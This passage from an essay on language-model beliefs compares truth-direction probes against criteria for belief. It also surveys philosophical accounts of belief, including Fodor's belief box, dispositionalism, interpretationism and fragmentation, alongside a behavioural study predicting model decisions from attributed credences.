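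The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. This could be important because a single head is a much more specific place to find a belief than the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of every head and layer. If the same head marked truth for cities, sums and medicine, it would be a strong candidate for a single belief variable, whereas a different best head for each subject would suggest that the model tracks truth separately for each one. With so many heads to search, one may also do well by luck unless researchers fix their choice before the final test.

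### Neither true nor false

Most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false, but a model may have no belief about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives the statement enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if both lack enough support.

To get examples of the third case, they invented names and combined them at random in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added these statements to true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, with and without "not", and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

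One study gave ordinary truth probes a way to abstain. It used a separate set of true and false statements to find which scores were typical of each label. A new statement could then receive one label, both or none, depending on its score, and the thresholds were set so that the assigned labels would include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Statements that received both labels or none were classified as "neither". The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, which suggests that they were detecting something other than the model's knowledge.

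Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It also learns which tokens to use instead of always using the last one. It transferred between subjects better than the other methods they tested.

They conclude that truth and falsehood aren't encoded as opposites, because the directions of the "true" and "false" probes were far from pointing in opposite ways. But this could happen even if a model had a single truth axis. Imagine activations with two numbers, one for truth and one for how unfamiliar the names are:

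| Statements | Average activation |
|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) |
| False | (−1, 0) |
| Invented | (0, 2) |

True and false are exact opposites in this example. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each group's average gives a "true" direction of (1.5, −1) and a "false" direction of (−1.5, −1). Their cosine is about −0.38, not −1, because both directions also point away from the unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's result is therefore compatible with one variable for truth and another for familiarity. In any case, uniformity requires a single decoding rule, which can use two or three directions.

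Some of the invented statements may also not be neutral. "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" is probably true if the words exist, since most pairs of words aren't synonyms. Scoring it as true might therefore be a sensible guess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that invented statements need further validation as examples of statements outside a model's knowledge.

Their steering experiment shows how a representation can do well on use but poorly on uniformity. They stopped each statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation along a truth direction. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. On a scale adjusted for noise, the average effect was 0.44 for their own "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for the difference between averages. The direction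 from Bürger and colleagues' method thus influenced the model almost as much as their own, though its probe transferred poorly between subjects. Part of the poor transfer reflects the scoring, which penalised probes designed for two answers when they misclassified invented statements.

### How the candidates compare

Coherence is the least tested of the four criteria, since most experiments stop at negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, leave it to future work to test whether a model that marks two statements as true also marks their conjunction as true. Tests of use are also narrow, mostly measuring true-or-false labels or the next few words. Few check whether these directions affect practical advice, as in the umbrella example.

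| Candidate | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark's directions from statements and their opposites | High on simple facts | Good on negation; complex statements need later layers | Good from number comparisons to translations in larger models | Strong effect on true-or-false labels, but not for every direction |
| Bürger and colleagues' general direction | 94% on simple statements | Good on negation | About 95% on the model's own lies; poor in tests that included invented statements | Affects the next words |
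| Ying and colleagues' general direction | 85–100% in each training domain | Little tested | Fits every training domain; new kinds of lie uncertain | Slightly worsened factual answers |
| Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple facts | Almost perfect after the early layers | Good on negation and "and" | Poor on counting | Untested |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe | Better than the two-way probes | Trained with negation; conjunctions untested | Best of the methods compared, over three subjects | Affects the next words |
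| Mendozza and Søgaard's probes | Strong in large models | Moderate | Consistent across domains after diverse training | Steering reliably changes behaviour |

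## Does having beliefs require a single representation?

No truth direction found so far clearly meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. But language models might still have beliefs even if they have no single belief representation. That depends on what a belief is, which philosophers have long debated.

### The belief box

Most philosophers of mind think that believing something involves having a mental representation of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Jerry Fodor thought that these representations were sentences in an inner language. The same sentence could be the content of a belief, a hope or a fear, and it counts as a belief because of its role, such as being available for reasoning and planning. Philosophers say, metaphorically, that a sentence with this role is in the "belief box".

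This picture combines two ideas that can come apart. One is that all beliefs share something that marks them as accepted, which is what truth probes look for. The other is that each belief is a separate inner state, which could come or go on its own. Some simple systems have one of these features without the other:

| System | Common mark of acceptance? | Separate state for each belief? |
|---|---|---|
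| A list of sentences with a tick beside each accepted one | Yes | Yes |
| A set of unrelated detectors, each with its own way of signalling one fact | No | Yes |
| A small neural network with one output unit for "true" | Yes | No |
| Two such networks for different subjects, with opposite output codes | No | No |

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small neural network to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither statement was in its training data. Yet no part of the network stores the fact that dogs have fur,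 because each weight helps to encode many statements.

In a network like this, the output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Its weights are therefore a linear truth probe for the hidden units, with an AUROC of 1 on all 16 statements. So neither a perfect truth direction nor a probe's failure to transfer would show whether a model's beliefs are separate states.

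Fodor's view makes inner structure essential to belief, so failed transfer could matter to it. But the belief box is defined by its role, and different mechanisms can play the same role, just as one storage device can use magnetic tape and another lasers. A model might mark truths about geography and arithmetic along different directions but still use both to work out whether a traveller in Osaka can afford a hotel. Both kinds of information would then be in the belief box. On Fodor's view, the failures would be more serious if the model couldn't combine information marked in different ways, because a belief is supposed to be available wherever it is relevant.

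### Do beliefs have to be separate states?

Ramsey and colleagues argued that common-sense psychology assumes *propositional modularity*, the idea that beliefs are separate states, have particular contents, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They were concerned with whether beliefs are separate, not with whether all beliefs share a feature.

For example, we can say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume that he reasoned from one or both of these beliefs, and that there is usually a fact about which he used.

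Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Networks of this kind have no separate parts that represent individual statements.
2. So the representation of a particular statement can't play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Common-sense psychology says that particular beliefs do play causal roles.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

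Ramsey and colleagues thought we would then have to conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't. They took no position on whether human memory works this way. They also admitted that a new theory can show that we were wrong about something without showing that it doesn't exist, as when Copernicus corrected earlier astronomers about the planets.

If we applied the argument to language models instead of human memory, a lack of separate states might mean that the models have no beliefs, but it wouldn't follow that people have none.

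Egan's main reply is that the second step doesn't follow from the first, because a representation can be spread across a network and still have effects. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if its chemical structure has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. The example is awkward because biochemists know exactly which chemical change is responsible, but her general point seems right. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted.

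Other critics suggested that a belief might be the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last much longer. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has the relevant pattern only while it is processing the statement. This objection also applies to truth probes, which read the same sort of temporary pattern. At best, a probe detects a judgment that the model makes on reading a statement, which philosophers call an *occurrent* belief. It doesn't detect the standing, or *dispositional*, belief that the model has the rest of the time.

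Egan sees no reason why standing and occurrent beliefs should have the same explanation. Standing beliefs might depend on a network's weights, and occurrent ones on its current activity. A language model could then have one standing belief about where Osaka is, stored in its weights, and represent the judgments it makes from that belief along different directions in different tasks. Failed transfer would give us evidence about the judgments, but much less about the standing belief.

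The question about Clouseau is also easier to test in a language model than in Ramsey and colleagues' network, which handles one statement at a time. A language model has a separate activation for each token. If a prompt includes one sentence about the hotel and another about the train, researchers can alter the activations for the hotel sentence and see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying. Schouten and colleagues did something similar with true premises, but those premises were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that beliefs acquired in training are separate states.

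### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers think inner structure matters only indirectly to whether someone has a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo, who arrives in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. We know almost nothing about his inner structure, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

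*Dispositionalists* hold that believing something is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Someone who believes that it's raining will tend to agree if you say so, take an umbrella, and be surprised to find the street dry. An old objection is that these dispositions depend on other beliefs and desires, since a person who likes getting wet may leave the umbrella at home. Another is that people can hide their beliefs. A Muscovite in 1937 might have thought that Stalin's purges were wrong and never shown it.

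Eric Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists respond by allowing other mental states into the account and counting private thoughts and feelings among the dispositions. They also allow for people who only partly fit the pattern. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous judgments of individuals are racist. A description of how she acts and reacts in different situations may be the best answer to the question of what she really believes.

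*Interpretationists*, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, start from how an observer would make sense of someone's behaviour. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on food, we can explain her behaviour by supposing that she believes a hurricane is coming. For Dennett, having beliefs is just behaving in complex ways that such explanations capture well, so he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs. Davidson imagines meeting a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language, and holds that believers are beings whose behaviour we could in principle interpret as speech that expresses their beliefs. Both accept that two conflicting interpretations may sometimes work equally well, with no fact about which is right.

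On either view, a model could lack a shared truth direction and still have beliefs. Finding such a direction also wouldn't show that the model has beliefs if its answers and advice had no sensible relation to what the direction marked. Internal evidence could still help to predict behaviour in untested situations, where a model with separate truth signals might be more likely to act inconsistently. It would also be valuable when a model, like the Muscovite, doesn't say what it believes.

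### Do attributed beliefs predict what models do?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural idea on nine models without looking at their activations. They asked whether a single number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** does a patient with this profile have chronic kidney disease?
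- **Werewolf**, a game of hidden roles: is this player a werewolf?
- **Social science:** will people in one condition of an experiment score higher on average than those in another?

Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decision prompts also gave a rule, which Smolin and Wilder worded in three ways:

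| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 if not. |
| Costs | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. |

These rules are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected payoff. For example, a model that believes the probability is 30% should accept the bet, because at that probability it is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. The model should also screen the patient under the other two rules.

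Smolin and Wilder then fitted a simple formula to the decisions. Write *z* for the model's degree of belief about a case, and logit(*p*) for the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The formula is

logit(probability of acting) = α + β·logit(*z*), with β above zero

Each prompt has its own α and β, which determine how high *z* must be before the model usually acts and how sharply its decisions change around that point. But the formula requires *z* to be the same for every answer about the same patient, and it requires the model to become more likely to act as *z* rises. Restrictions like these are needed because, as Wilder explains in a blog post, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could account for any behaviour.

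After fitting the formula to one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a new case to infer *z*, then predicted the model's other answers about that case. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Giving each case a second number, as if the model had two relevant beliefs or attitudes, made almost no difference.

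For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. Weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder still think it can be useful to attribute beliefs to these models, since their decisions varied systematically with *z*, even if they didn't convert *z* into decisions consistently.

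These results support attributing beliefs to the strongest models, but *z* isn't a mark shared by everything a model accepts. It is one number about one patient or player, and a model could arrive at its numbers for patients and players in different ways. Smolin and Wilder came closest to testing Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity when they fitted a shared version of the formula to two domains and used it in the third. The predictions for the best models remained accurate, so these models must turn degrees of belief into decisions in much the same way in all three domains. This uniformity in behaviour needn't come from one direction in the activations.

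A short program that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also do very well on this test. Interpretationists could accept that the program has a very simple sort of belief, as Dennett does for chess programs, or require a wider range of behaviour before attributing belief. The prompts also asked only for straightforward judgments and never told the model to lie or play a character, which is where truth probes and behaviour have disagreed most clearly.

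#### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to discuss such results without first deciding whether models have beliefs. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that the definition captures what belief is. Someone who follows Fodor could therefore agree that the best models have quasi-beliefs about patients and still doubt that they have beliefs. Those quasi-beliefs could depend on one internal variable or many.

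Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not as the model itself. If so, opposite truth-probe readings in two conversations might belong to two quasi-believers, neither of which contradicts itself.

Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing a model from its individual runs. They had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But evidence from one run usually still helped predict answers in another, so the runs didn't have completely separate beliefs.

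### Several bodies of belief in one believer

A single believer can also hold beliefs that conflict. David Lewis reported that he had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. But Lewis didn't believe everything, and he could usually find his way around.

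His explanation was that his beliefs were divided into overlapping *fragments*, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and no fragment contained all three beliefs. Robert Stalnaker similarly held that one person's behaviour can arise from several belief states at once.

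Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such minds with an *access table*, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. One of their examples is a witness to a crime, who confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces from line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard:

| Situation | Information available to the witness |
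|---|---|
| Recognising the criminal | He had a thin face and a beard. |
| Helping to draw the criminal | He had a fat face and no beard. |

If we say that the witness believes the man had a beard, we predict the wrong drawing. If we say that she is unsure, we can't explain her confidence in either situation. Even "She is confused about the beard" leaves out which answer she gives in which situation, because it would be just as true of a witness who picked out clean-shaven men and described a bearded one to the artist.

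Fragmentation theorists hold that having beliefs doesn't require a single body of information that is available in every context. Andy Egan has suggested that creatures like us may need some fragmentation, because our senses produce beliefs immediately but aren't perfectly reliable.

A model whose truth readings vary by context could be a fragmented believer. But Elga and Rayo say that access tables don't specify a mechanism and that their rows needn't correspond to parts of the mind. A witness might mark all accepted information the same way internally but recall different information in different situations. Conversely, a model might mark truth along several directions and still be able to use all of its information everywhere. We therefore can't infer an access table from failed probes.

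#### Explanation or redescription?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that appealing to fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. A fragmentation theorist might propose a law that if you believe something, you will act on it whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But Norby sees no account of what it means for a fragment to be active, except that the beliefs in it are guiding your behaviour. The proposed law would then mean only that you will act on a belief whenever you are disposed to act on it.

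Explanations of failed probes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a probe trained on trivia questions fails on arithmetic, and we say that the model's beliefs about arithmetic belong to a different fragment. If the failure is our only evidence for that fragment, we have renamed the failure without explaining it.

A weaker law would be that if you believe something, you will act on it in some situations. Norby replies that this doesn't distinguish believing something from going along with it. If someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you may talk as if the tooth were gold, even though you know it isn't. Similarly, a model playing a mapmaker who thinks Paris is in Japan talks as if it were there. Under the weaker law, every role a model played would give it new beliefs.

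Elga and Rayo's account can answer some of this. They think a person must have enough of the dispositions we ordinarily associate with a belief to hold it, so access to the information in one situation isn't enough. They also require the situations in the table to be broad enough to describe behaviour systematically. A table with a few rows would be informative if it correctly predicted a model's behaviour on hundreds of tasks, but one with a separate row for every dataset would only repeat the results.

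#### What fragmentation would predict

To explain why probes fail, the theory must predict which contexts share a truth direction. Elga and Rayo don't predict this, but we can if we assume that each fragment has its own direction. Contexts should then share a direction when the model uses the same information in them. A fact learned in one context should spread most easily to others with the same direction. Contradictions should mostly occur between contexts with different directions, and the model should detect them more easily when those contexts appear together in one prompt.

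The evidence from counting fits this poorly. Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple facts about cities transferred poorly to statements that counted cities by country. Yet to judge whether exactly two cities on a list are in Japan, a model needs the same facts about where those cities are. With a list of two cities, a probe trained on the counting task was almost perfect, so the model evidently could use those facts. A difference in processing, such as counting instead of recalling a fact, explains the change of direction more easily. It would also explain why answer probes transfer best between tasks that call for similar skills.

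Ying and colleagues' results look more like Lewis's overlapping fragments, since many directions seemed to be shared by some domains but not all. But similar wording or processing could explain these groups of domains just as well. To tell the difference, we would also need to know whether the model combines information more easily within the groups than between them.

Fragmentation also makes predictions about behaviour, which don't depend on any assumption about directions. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent one state of mind by a family of credences, each tied to a particular kind of choice. A language model fragmented in this way might have one degree of belief when asked for a probability and another when offered a bet. If the two varied independently from patient to patient, no single *z* could predict both answers. Smolin and Wilder's results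 therefore count against this kind of fragmentation in the strongest models, at least for the prompts they used. Their test wouldn't reveal a constant gap between the two degrees of belief, because a different α for each prompt could account for it.

The strongest evidence for fragmentation may come from the long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. After a conversation about chakras, their model's answers became wrong on that topic but not on general questions. The conversation may have activated a separate body of information about chakras, which the model then used to answer. But role-play would produce the same pattern, and playing a role doesn't require a second set of beliefs.
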